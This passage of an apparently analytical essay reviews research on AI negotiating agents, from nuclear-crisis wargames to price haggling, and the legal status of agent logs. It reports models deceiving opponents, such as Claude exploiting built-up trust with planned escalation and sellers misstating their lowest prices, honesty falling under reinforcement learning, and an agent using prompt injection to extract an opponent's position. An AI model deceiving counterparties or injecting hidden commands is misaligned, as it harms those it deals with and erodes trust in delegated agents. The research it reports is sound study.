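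Claude more often misled its opponents by doing more than it had announced. Of its actions low on the ladder, 84% matched its signals, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further. Payne thinks Claude was building trust in order to exploit it later, and Claude's written reasoning gives this some support. In one example from *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's short account of the study, Claude expected its rival to count on continued restraint and planned a "dramatic escalation" to exploit the mistake. The percentages exaggerate the pattern, though, because Payne seems to have sorted turns by what Claude did. A nuclear threat that Claude didn't carry out would count among its low-level actions.

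The models could also make conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, I will do that", which are closer to the buyer's ultimatum. Payne counted 285 of these, 241 by GPT-5.2, 34 by Claude and 10 by Gemini. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 repeatedly failed to back up its threats, yet opponents de-escalated after them about as often as after Claude's (27% against 29%). Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so the threats may have had no effect.

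### Dropped threats, but no concessions

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures of restraint to unconditional surrender. No model chose any of them in any game. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times (6.9% of choices).

Payne concludes that the models would reduce violence but never accommodate an opponent. They could still back down quietly by letting a threat lapse, and they often did. In one game where each side believed its government's survival was at stake, GPT-5.2 signaled a nuclear threat (350) on turn 18 but took only conventional action (80).

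On the next turn it signaled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725), and this time its action matched the signal. Gemini had decided that its opponent was bluffing and planned to "double down and call that bluff", and it lost the game. Germany dismissed Russia's warning in 1914 in much the same way.

The rules of the game help explain why no model conceded. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, so a model that conceded alone lost territory. A model couldn't make its concession conditional on one from the other side, agree on a private trade or bring in a mediator. The scenarios also included warnings against weakness. In one, allied countries had said they would reconsider their alliances if the leader backed down.

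A model also could not drop a threat unnoticed, because a panel showed each side its opponent's signals and actions for the last five turns and marked whether they matched. After reviewing GPT-5.2's record, Claude concluded that it was dealing with "systematic bluffers".

The models could have excused some of their escalation as accidental. At nuclear levels, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident. This happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did. Some planned to benefit from looking reckless. A human buyer in a similar position might have called the supplier to explain that the message had come out stronger than intended.

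### Credibility and deadlines

Payne also argues that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict, which would count against the hope that honest delegates will fight less. The evidence is three games in which a model played a copy of itself:

| | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude against Claude** | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| **GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2** | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
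| **Gemini against Gemini** | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The Claude game fits Payne's argument, but the other two don't. The copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The copies of Gemini had little credibility and made a nuclear move first. The Claude game does show that two models can believe each other's threats and still fight, but three games, each with a different scenario, can't show that believing the threats made the fight come sooner.

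The evidence on deadlines is stronger. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, although half of those ended in a win well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (close to a final warning before nuclear war). Claude was about equally aggressive in both kinds of game.

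In one game, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win all of a disputed mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and reasoned that the alternative to a nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a strike and won.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so some of the effect may be due to the scenarios' wording. One told the models that success required "decisive nuclear action". The Friday deadline also differs from Payne's because it puts pressure on the supplier rather than on the buyer's agent. A closer match would be a savings target the agent must meet by the end of the quarter. If GPT-5.2's behavior carried over, an agent that had let its ultimatums lapse since January might act on one in the last week of March.

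Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since replaced the models that Payne tested.

### Was it the models or the game?

Two articles in *War on the Rocks*, an American website about national security, offer different explanations for the escalation. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that it comes from the texts on which developers train their models. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie also object that games between models reveal little about how people would behave in a war. That objection matters less for AI delegates, because the question there is how the models themselves behave.

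League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the game itself causes the escalation. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and ran their own simulated crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

1. At first each side set its own goals. The models carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
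2. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The models again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
3. Finally, they gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. The game turned nuclear.

League and Dawson ran only a few games of each kind. Their setup differed from Payne's in its goals and in allowing free-form moves, and they don't know which difference mattered. Red's objective was the main change between their second and third games, which suggests that the goals mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the menu of moves separately.

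If goals are the cause, that is a problem for delegation, because a purchasing agent always has a goal. "Get the price down" amounts to an instruction to settle a dispute on the buyer's terms.

Giving models a fixed menu of options doesn't seem to be enough to make them escalate. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a country should do in 76 crises. The models had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they recommended nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers.

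Each crisis in this test was a single question, and no opponent replied. The results show how readily models recommend a threat, but not what they would do after it failed, so a model that often threatens and rarely strikes is not necessarily bluffing.

A menu of options can still hide a model's willingness to compromise. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Payne's ladder had no conditional concessions, so a model willing to concede something in exchange for something else could not offer to do so.

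Jensen and colleagues also asked every model each question five times. In 24% of the crises, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others. If purchasing agents are as inconsistent, one that sends an ultimatum on Tuesday and decides on Friday whether to carry it out may back down even if nothing has changed. A company would also need more than one trial to learn how often its agent follows through.

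The models' advice also depended on the client. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Language may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, the paper found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

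### Lying about prices, then giving way

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer's maximum price was always higher than the seller's minimum, so a deal could always benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. They traded if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, and got nothing if they never reached a deal.

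In some trials, one agent knew both sides' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range containing its opponent's. GPT-5.2 then rated the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without misleading anyone. Average scores fell between 1.01 and 1.26 for all five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 itself, GPT-5.5 and a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

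In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. In another, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed that its lowest price was about $1 higher than it really was. Schelling's buyer bluffs in the same way when he says he won't pay more than sixteen, though he would pay twenty.

Bluffing didn't win better deals. The uninformed agents were mildly trusting but still got the larger share of the gain. When the Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both sides' limits, it captured 29% of the available gain and the buyer captured 70%. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious demand and the informed one moved towards it.

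In every condition, the models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials, usually after two to five rounds. The informed sellers made false claims and still took less than half of the gain, so many of them probably bluffed and then quietly retreated below the limits they had claimed.

The rules made it easy to concede, because a concession was just a new number and refusing to make one risked losing the whole gain. In Payne's crises, a concession lost territory and could not secure a settlement. The contrast supports League and Dawson's suspicion that behavior depends on the game, although the two studies also used different models.

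### Fixed targets and steady concessions

Some negotiating models stick to a target whatever their bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people in negotiations over a house. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. People typically settled at $230,000. The models, each bargaining with a copy of itself, typically settled between $225,000 and $228,500, and the model buyers' offers centered on the seller's lowest price.

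Shah and colleagues varied how much time each side had and how good its alternatives were. The models adjusted little, or in the wrong direction. When GPT-4o-mini had details of the house and its market, its median price was $225,000 in all six situations, whether the seller's bargaining position was strong or weak.

Shah and colleagues measured how each side conceded by fitting a curve to its offers, *y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*), where *x* is the turn and *y* the offer. The curve is flat, then steep, then flat again, and the steep part lasts about 1.32/|*a*| turns. Their rigidity index is the share of the *T* turns outside the steep part, or 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*). A score near 1 means the negotiator held firm and then conceded in a burst, while a score near 0 means it conceded steadily throughout.

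Human buyers scored 0.64 and model buyers scored between 0.01 and 0.39, so the models conceded more steadily than people even though their targets hardly moved. A buyer who concedes a little every turn will struggle to convince the seller that the current offer is final. Human and model sellers were both fairly rigid.

The models occasionally bluffed. o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations and GPT-4.1-nano in 5%, compared with 3% for people. But when selling, three of the four models often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions, which prevents an agent from keeping up a bluff for the person it represents.

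Two older models made concessions even more readily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, with 216 people and with Bayesian agents in a game in which three players traded colored chips. Bayesian agents are statistical programs that estimate what the other players will accept and update the estimate after each reply.

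The Bayesian agents made greedy offers that others often rejected, yet their groups achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible gain. In the version with three kinds of chip, people achieved 59% and language models 62%. The language models made generous offers that other copies usually accepted, while people proposed fairer trades and were refused more often. Automated negotiators can therefore be much tougher than these language models if someone builds them that way. Rejected offers did little damage in this game because players had more turns, but the Bayesian agents' approach would be riskier in a dispute where one refusal can end the relationship.

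### What happens when people make agents tougher

A company can also make a language model tougher by changing its instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job. Any of them could walk away. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

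Warm agents reached more deals but got less out of each. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they reached. In this early version of the study, which covered about 120,000 negotiations, dominance had no significant effect on whether the two sides reached a deal.

The published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to cause an impasse. "Aggressive" may cover coldness as well as dominance, which would reconcile the two accounts. Either way, a buyer who wants the supplier to keep negotiating has more reason to tell the agent to be friendly than ruthless.

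One contestant's agent could get past an opponent's bluff by hiding commands in its messages that made the opposing agent reveal its bargaining position, a technique called prompt injection. This agent claimed more value than any other, although its opponents rated it among the worst to deal with. Telling an agent privately that a threat is empty would help it avoid an unwanted break with a supplier, but the supplier's agent might use prompt injection to extract the admission. Newer models may resist such commands better than GPT-4o-mini did.

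Training can also make an agent a tougher negotiator. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned the most reward. They rewarded the model only for its share of the gain from a deal, so it earned nothing if it failed to reach one.

Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the gap between the two sides' limits, and training the seller raised it by 35% to 47%. Honesty also fell, by 0.35 points on the four-point scale for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller, although the training did not reward lying. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer lost money by agreeing.

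When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both sides of a negotiation, it made fewer deals. In some conditions, the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. The model's messages stayed as bland as before while its offers moved past the other side's limit. A supplier who relied on the tone of such an agent's messages would have no warning that the talks were about to fail.

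These results come from a small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and each negotiation was independent of the others. An agent that met the same supplier every month might learn that lying has bad consequences. But a company that trained its agent only on the price of each deal would give it much the same incentive as this model had.

### No principal who bluffs

None of these experiments tested how a model bargains for someone who is bluffing. Payne's models played the leaders and decided for themselves whether to mean their signals. In the price experiments, the models received a limit and made up their own bluffs. Some contestants at MIT may have told their agents to bluff, but Vaccaro and colleagues rated the instructions for warmth and dominance and didn't check whether the agents' threats were sincere.

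The evidence therefore covers bluffs that models choose to make. It doesn't show what a model would do with a threat that somebody else dictated. The models are also out of date, since even the newest in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, have successors.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give an agent control of a simulated ordering system and have its principal tell it to give a supplier an ultimatum. Some principals would mean it, some would admit privately that it was a bluff, and others would be angry and not state their intentions. The supplier would then refuse, and the researchers would record whether the agent cancelled the contract, consulted its principal or let the Friday deadline pass. They could also have the supplier's agent ask directly whether the threat was real.

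## Do negotiation logs end the deniable concession?

A researcher who ran that test would have a record of which threats the agent had dropped. A company that uses such an agent may have the same record, even if both sides would rather forget what happened. How much harm the record does depends on who can read it and why people prefer to concede in private.

### Why people give way more easily in private

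If leaders lose support by dropping a public threat, those who want to sound serious should threaten in public. Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) adds that the target of the threat also has an audience at home, which earlier models had left out. Publicity makes a threat harder to obey because the target's own supporters watch their leader give in. Yielding to a private threat does the leader less political damage, so in Kurizaki's model a private threat of limited credibility can work as well as a fully credible public one.

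The earlier model of the packaging dispute can produce the same result. The supplier loses 20 if the buyer carries out the threat, and it loses between 0 and 30 by yielding. Suppose anyone seen giving way loses a further 14, an invented figure that makes the two kinds of threat equally effective.

- **In private**, the buyer follows through 30% of the time and, as before, the supplier yields in 20% of disputes.
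- **In public**, dropping the threat would cost the buyer 14 and carrying it out costs only 6, so the buyer carries out every threat. The supplier loses 20 by resisting, or 14 plus the price cut by yielding. It therefore yields only if the price cut costs less than 6, which is again 20% of disputes.

The two threats win equally often, but the private one ends the contract in 24% of disputes and the public one in 80%.

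Kurizaki's example is the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt let the British government know privately that he would impose the border himself if a joint tribunal failed to agree on one. The British judge on the tribunal sided with the Americans, and Britain never had to admit that it had yielded to a threat.

Private threats may even be more believable than public ones. Min and fellow political scientist Azusa Katagiri photographed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. They used text analysis to measure how determined the Soviet Union sounded each week in public and in private, and how determined the White House thought it was. Private statements influenced the White House more than public ones, though Soviet actions influenced it most. Min and Katagiri think private statements had more influence than public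 ones because officials cannot keep up with everything a rival says in public, whereas private messages are rare, precise and meant for one reader. Private threats may lose that advantage with AI delegates, which can read everything.

### The missiles in Turkey

A private concession helped end the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in return for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. Many of President Kennedy's advisers opposed an open trade because allies might conclude that America would sacrifice them to protect itself. That evening the president's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, but that Moscow must not present this as part of a deal. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would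 withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

On October 29 Dobrynin delivered a letter from Khrushchev that described the trade explicitly. Robert Kennedy returned it the next day. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Kennedy said such a letter might become public years later and damage his political career.

The deal stayed secret for decades because few people knew of it and both governments kept their papers closed. Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis obscured it, and the book's editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted in 1989 that he had altered the account. If Kennedy had sent an AI delegate to see Dobrynin, its instructions would have been the kind of document he refused to keep.

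### What the agent writes down, and who reads it

An AI agent produces a record as a by-product of its work. As Reid and colleagues describe, it plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. Each turn of this loop passes text between the model and the software around it, and the software can store that text cheaply. For the packaging dispute, it might include:

- **Instructions**, such as the buyer's furious order and any later remark that it was a bluff.
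- **Drafts**, including a milder message that the buyer rejected.
- **Reasoning**, such as the agent's estimate that replacing the supplier would take months.
- **Tool calls**, meaning the agent's requests to other software. If the agent never searched for another supplier, the threat was probably empty.

Different readers can see different parts of this, and each makes different ways of backing down harder.

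| Reader | What they can usually see | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| **The buyer's own company** | The whole log | Letting a deadline lapse unnoticed, or hiding half of a private trade |
| **The supplier** | Only the messages it received | Claiming a misunderstanding, if it ever sees the instructions |
| **Courts and the public** | Whatever a judge orders or somebody leaks | Redefining the demand, or presenting one's own terms as a mediator's idea |

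Most dropped threats matter mainly to the buyer's own company. A boss is unlikely to read six months of logs, but could ask a language model to list every ultimatum the purchasing department failed to carry out. That takes minutes, so the buyer can no longer rely on nobody looking.

The supplier learns much less. It has the ultimatum and can see that Friday passed without a cancellation, as it could when people wrote their own emails. It would need the buyer's instructions to tell whether the message "came out too strongly" or repeated what the buyer had dictated, and those stay with the buyer's company unless a court orders their release or somebody leaks them.

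### Which logs the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A purchasing agent is probably not high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the amended Act by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of high-risk fields, but not purchasing. An agent that sets employees' terms of work might qualify, and so might some AI mediators, because the Act's list also includes certain uses in alternative dispute resolution.

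General-purpose agents are harder to classify. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, draft European Commission guidance applies the stricter rules to companies that sell agent platforms for many purposes, unless they consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts. A purchasing department could therefore get an agent with full logging because the vendor also sells the same product to recruiters.

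None of these logging duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed fields. AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The amending law took effect a week before the original start date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The US Justice Department has given companies a different reason to keep logs. On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records give a reliable account of the instructions, decisions and warnings around its use of AI, and of what the AI did. In *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, Robinson (2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight.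 Blanche's memo singles out zero data retention, under which a model's provider does not store prompts and answers. Prosecutors are to ask whether choosing this arrangement was reasonable given the risks.

Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require companies to keep records in any particular way. It matters only if prosecutors investigate a company, and an empty threat to a supplier is rarely a crime. But a company can't know in advance which negotiations an investigator will ask about, so a cautious legal department may decide to log them all.

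### Settlement talks and Rule 408

American law gives some protection to people who make concessions while settling a legal dispute. Under Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, neither side may use offers or statements from settlement talks to prove or disprove the disputed claim or its amount, or to show that a witness has contradicted an earlier statement. Without such a rule, the other side could quote a company's $50,000 settlement offer in court as an admission of fault.

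The rule would do little for the buyer. It applies only to a disputed claim, and two companies haggling over next year's prices don't have one. If the buyer cancelled and the supplier alleged a breach of contract, the rule could cover their talks from then on, but not the ultimatum that led to the dispute. Even when the rule applies, a court may admit settlement talks for some purposes, such as showing that a witness is biased.

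Rule 408 restricts only the use of settlement talks as evidence. It doesn't stop the other side from demanding records of the talks before trial, or from showing them to a journalist, though a confidentiality agreement might. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the talks deserve more protection. The Sixth Circuit recognized a privilege for them in 2003, but the Federal Circuit declined to in 2012.

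### Are conversations with an AI privileged?

A company might hope lawyer-client privilege would keep its logs out of court. *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) was the first American ruling on whether that privilege covers a defendant's conversations with a public AI model. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors, had used Claude to work out his defense and later gave the results to his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these conversations when it searched his home.

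Rakoff found that they failed at least two of the three requirements for the privilege:

1. The conversations were not between a client and a lawyer, because Claude isn't one.
2. They were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to keep what users typed and to disclose it to others, including regulators.
3. Heppner was not using Claude to get legal advice from his lawyers, who had not asked him to use it. Rakoff considered this a closer question.

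Another doctrine protects "work product", the material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Rakoff ruled that it did not apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reveal his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff added that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it.

Other judges have been more protective. Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, describes four civil cases in which courts treated at least some AI-assisted preparation as work product. In one of them, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan judge found that a plaintiff had not given up protection by using ChatGPT, because AI programs are "tools, not persons" and using one did not count as telling a third party. In the Texas case, according to Duane Morris' *What Happens In AI Tools Doesn't Stay In AI Tools* (2026), the court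 protected most of a party's ChatGPT conversations but ordered some disclosures.

This disagreement hardly affects the packaging dispute, because all these people were preparing for court, while the buyer was trying to get a discount. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), another law firm's guide, predicts that business use by non-lawyers who don't expect a lawsuit will probably get no protection. Courts generally treat AI conversations like emails, so each side in a lawsuit can normally demand the other's if they are relevant.

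### A pressure campaign read aloud in court

One company's AI-assisted bargaining strategy has already been exposed in this way. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.*, Will (2026) decided a dispute over the South Korean games company Krafton's purchase of the studio that made *Subnautica*. Krafton had paid $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. In May 2025, Krafton's finance team forecast that a sequel would trigger a payment of about $192 million.

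Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, asked ChatGPT for help. It told him that the payment would be difficult to cancel, and later drew up a strategy in case the two sides failed to reach a deal. The strategy included a "pressure and leverage package", taking control of the studio's publishing rights, and combining hardball and softball tactics so that moderates within the studio could push for a compromise.

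Krafton followed most of this advice and fired the studio's three leaders. In March 2026 Will ruled that Krafton had breached the contract and that its justifications for the firings were pretexts. The court reinstated the studio's chief executive and gave the studio more time to earn the payment.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT conversations. The court still knew about one of them because he had complained to a colleague about ChatGPT's answer, and it could read the strategy because he had shared it with another colleague.

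ChatGPT advised Kim but did not negotiate for him. The log of an agent that negotiates could reveal more, since it would connect the plan to each message and action that followed. The plan also included ways for both sides to compromise, such as keeping room to negotiate over the frozen payment. That flexibility might have helped settle the dispute quietly, but in court it was part of the evidence that Krafton had planned a takeover.

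### What happens when people know about the record

Some of the best evidence on this comes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. Its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes and had kept transcripts going back to 1976, though most members believed that no word-for-word record survived. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress about the transcripts in October 1993, and the committee soon agreed to publish them after about five years. Economists could then compare how members spoke before and after learning of the record.

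Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in a 2008 study that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyze the topics members discussed, and found that less experienced members came better prepared and cited more data but took less part in policy debate. Their measure of how much members influenced one another suggested that the better preparation mattered more than the lost debate.

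Committee members are colleagues, not opponents, and nobody at these meetings was threatening to leave. The studies therefore show that a record makes people more guarded, but not that it makes them refuse to concede. Buyers who know about the log might likewise prepare better and write fewer angry ultimatums, which would reduce conflict, but they might also be less willing to think aloud about what they could give up.

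*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) presents a theoretical model that deals more directly with conflict. Members of two groups repeatedly meet in pairs, an older member of one with a younger member of the other, and choose between peace and conflict. "Bad" groups always choose conflict. Normal groups prefer peace, but only if they are confident enough that the other side will choose it too.

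Each player gets 1 if both choose peace and 0 if both choose conflict. A player who attacks a peaceful opponent gets *g*, which is less than 1, and the victim loses *ℓ*. A normal player therefore chooses peace only if the chance that the other player will do so is at least *ℓ*/(1 + *ℓ* − *g*). With *g* = 0.5 and *ℓ* = 1, this threshold is two-thirds.

Members remember from their youth only whether the older player they met seemed peaceful, and with probability *ε* they remember it wrongly. An older member who remembers an attack may therefore attack first. Before acting, this member can give up some of its payoff to send the younger one a private reassurance. Bad groups sometimes send it too, so it is never fully convincing, and if the sacrifice is small, even normal senders attack after sending it. If the sacrifice is large enough to prevent this, but not so large that nobody sends the reassurance,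 it stops some conflicts from starting. It does not shorten the others, which last 1/*ε* meetings on average, or ten if members misremember one time in ten.

The results change if there is any chance that a reassurance will leak, together with what happened next. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov show that two opposite outcomes are then possible:

- After a leaked success, in which both sides kept the peace, everyone in the normal groups expects peace and chooses it forever.
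- After a leaked failure, everyone expects conflict, and even the normal groups fight forever.

Both outcomes depend on self-fulfilling expectations, so the model doesn't predict which will happen. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend public promises where people reliably treat one success as a fresh start, and private channels otherwise.

The message in this model is a peace offer, so applying the model to a dropped threat requires a further inference. Suppose a log leaks in which the buyer offers a larger order to make up for the ultimatum. If the supplier accepted, other suppliers may expect the buyer to be reasonable. If the supplier took the order and still raised its prices, other buyers may decide never to offer anything. Neither effect is likely to be permanent, because companies change their staff and suppliers have other information to go on.

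### What honest companies gain from logs

Some companies would be glad to have their logs read. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a government planning to exploit another has to discuss the plan internally, and that hiding those discussions is difficult and makes the policy less effective. If outsiders know this, they have more reason to trust a friendly government when no hostile plans have come to light. A buyer who means every threat could benefit in the same way. Refusing to make empty threats helps the buyer only if suppliers know about the policy, and an auditor with access to the logs could vouch for it.

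Logs can also help a negotiator justify a retreat. A buyer who tells the boss they conceded because the supplier offered free delivery can point to the timestamped offer in the log.

Logs also help detect fraud. A buyer who tells the boss about only half of a private trade may be saving face or taking a bribe from the supplier. The two look the same from outside, so a company that wants to catch bribes has to be able to see face-saving trades too.

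Secrecy can also mislead people who were not involved. For more than two decades, most Americans could believe that Khrushchev had withdrawn his missiles because Kennedy stood firm and gave up almost nothing, which is a dangerous lesson to take into the next crisis.

### Sealing, deleting or delaying the record

A company that wants these benefits without exposing every concession has to limit who can read the log, though the limits don't have to be perfect. Suppose again that whoever gives way loses 14, but only if the log is disclosed, and that both sides know how likely disclosure is.

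| Chance that the log comes out | Supplier yields | Contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 24% |
| 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 40% | 1% | 30% |
| 50% | 43% | 57% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% |

A small chance of exposure does little harm. It mainly discourages the supplier from yielding, and the buyer still drops most threats. Once the chance passes about 43%, the buyer expects to lose more by retreating than the 6 it would lose by carrying out the threat, so it carries out every threat and far more contracts end. This threshold is lower when the concession is more embarrassing. If the buyer lost 60 from exposure instead of 14, the threshold would be 10%.

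The company could seal the log so that nobody can open it unless there is a serious allegation. Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) describes the closest legal example, a November 2026 court order in *Air-Evac EMS v. Aetna*. The two sides agreed to protect the prompts, outputs and logs of the AI tools each used for the lawsuit, but the judge can still order disclosure for good cause. The agreement covers preparation for one case, not earlier business dealings, and two companies that only trade with each other have no judge to enforce a similar promise. They could write one into their supply contract, but it wouldn't bind a prosecutor.

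A sealed log is also useless to the company's own agents, and a recent Kansas ruling suggests why giving them access could be risky. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb is suing over a trademark, let an AI agent on his computer read Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had never uploaded anything, because the files stayed on his drive. The judge ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files to an AI tool, and that Tillman had broken the court's order by not certifying the required safeguards first. A company that seals its old negotiation logs and then lets an agent search them for useful tactics might break its own seal in the same way.

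The company could delete its logs after, say, 30 days. This would work for ordinary bluffs, because few dropped threats lead to a lawsuit. The supplier would still have the ultimatum, but the records most likely to show that it was a bluff, the buyer's instructions and the agent's reasoning, would be gone.

Deleting logs becomes risky once the company should expect a lawsuit, because it must then preserve relevant records, and a judge can penalize it for losing them. The company also can't be sure that its AI provider will delete its own copy. According to Katten's guide, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. People also quote their AI conversations to colleagues, as Kim discovered.

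A compromise would be to keep messages, approvals and orders for years and delete drafts and reasoning within weeks. That would preserve much of the evidence of fraud. It is harder to decide whether to keep the buyer's instructions, because they are the clearest evidence of a bluff, but Blanche specifically told prosecutors to ask about them.

Logs could stay closed for a fixed period and then open to auditors or researchers. Min and Katagiri could study the Berlin Crisis only because governments had kept their private messages and eventually released them. A five-year delay would outlast most price negotiations, so the buyer could bluff this year without harming next year's talks. But a delay protects the negotiator's career less than it protects the current negotiation. The Federal Reserve's members became more guarded despite a five-year delay, and Robert Kennedy worried about a letter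 that might not surface for decades.

Under all of these arrangements, the buyer's own boss can see the concession unless the company chooses to hide it. A buyer who wants to drop Friday's threat without leaving a record can still phone the supplier, as long as a person answers and no AI assistant is taking notes for either of them.

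## Can a party blame the machine and concede?

A phone call keeps the retreat off the record, but the buyer may still have to explain to the boss why the price never fell. People in this position often credit the terms to somebody else. If a mediator from the trade association suggests a six-month price freeze, the buyer can report that the company accepted a sensible proposal, which sounds better than saying it backed down.

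AI could supply an excuse in two ways. An AI mediator could propose the terms, or the buyer could say that the company's own agent made the threat or struck the deal.

### Three audiences for an excuse

The buyer may want an excuse so as not to feel weak. They may also want one to give the supplier, because a concession affects how firm the buyer will look next time. And they may need one for their constituents, the people they negotiate for. Here that means a boss, but it could be a board or an electorate.

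The supplier doesn't have to believe the excuse. Schelling pointed out that an opponent has reason to help a committed bargainer back down, so a supplier that wants to keep the account will agree that the trade association had a good idea, even if it privately concludes that the buyer was bluffing. The boss has no reason to play along, so the excuse has to convince them.

### What a mediator's proposal does

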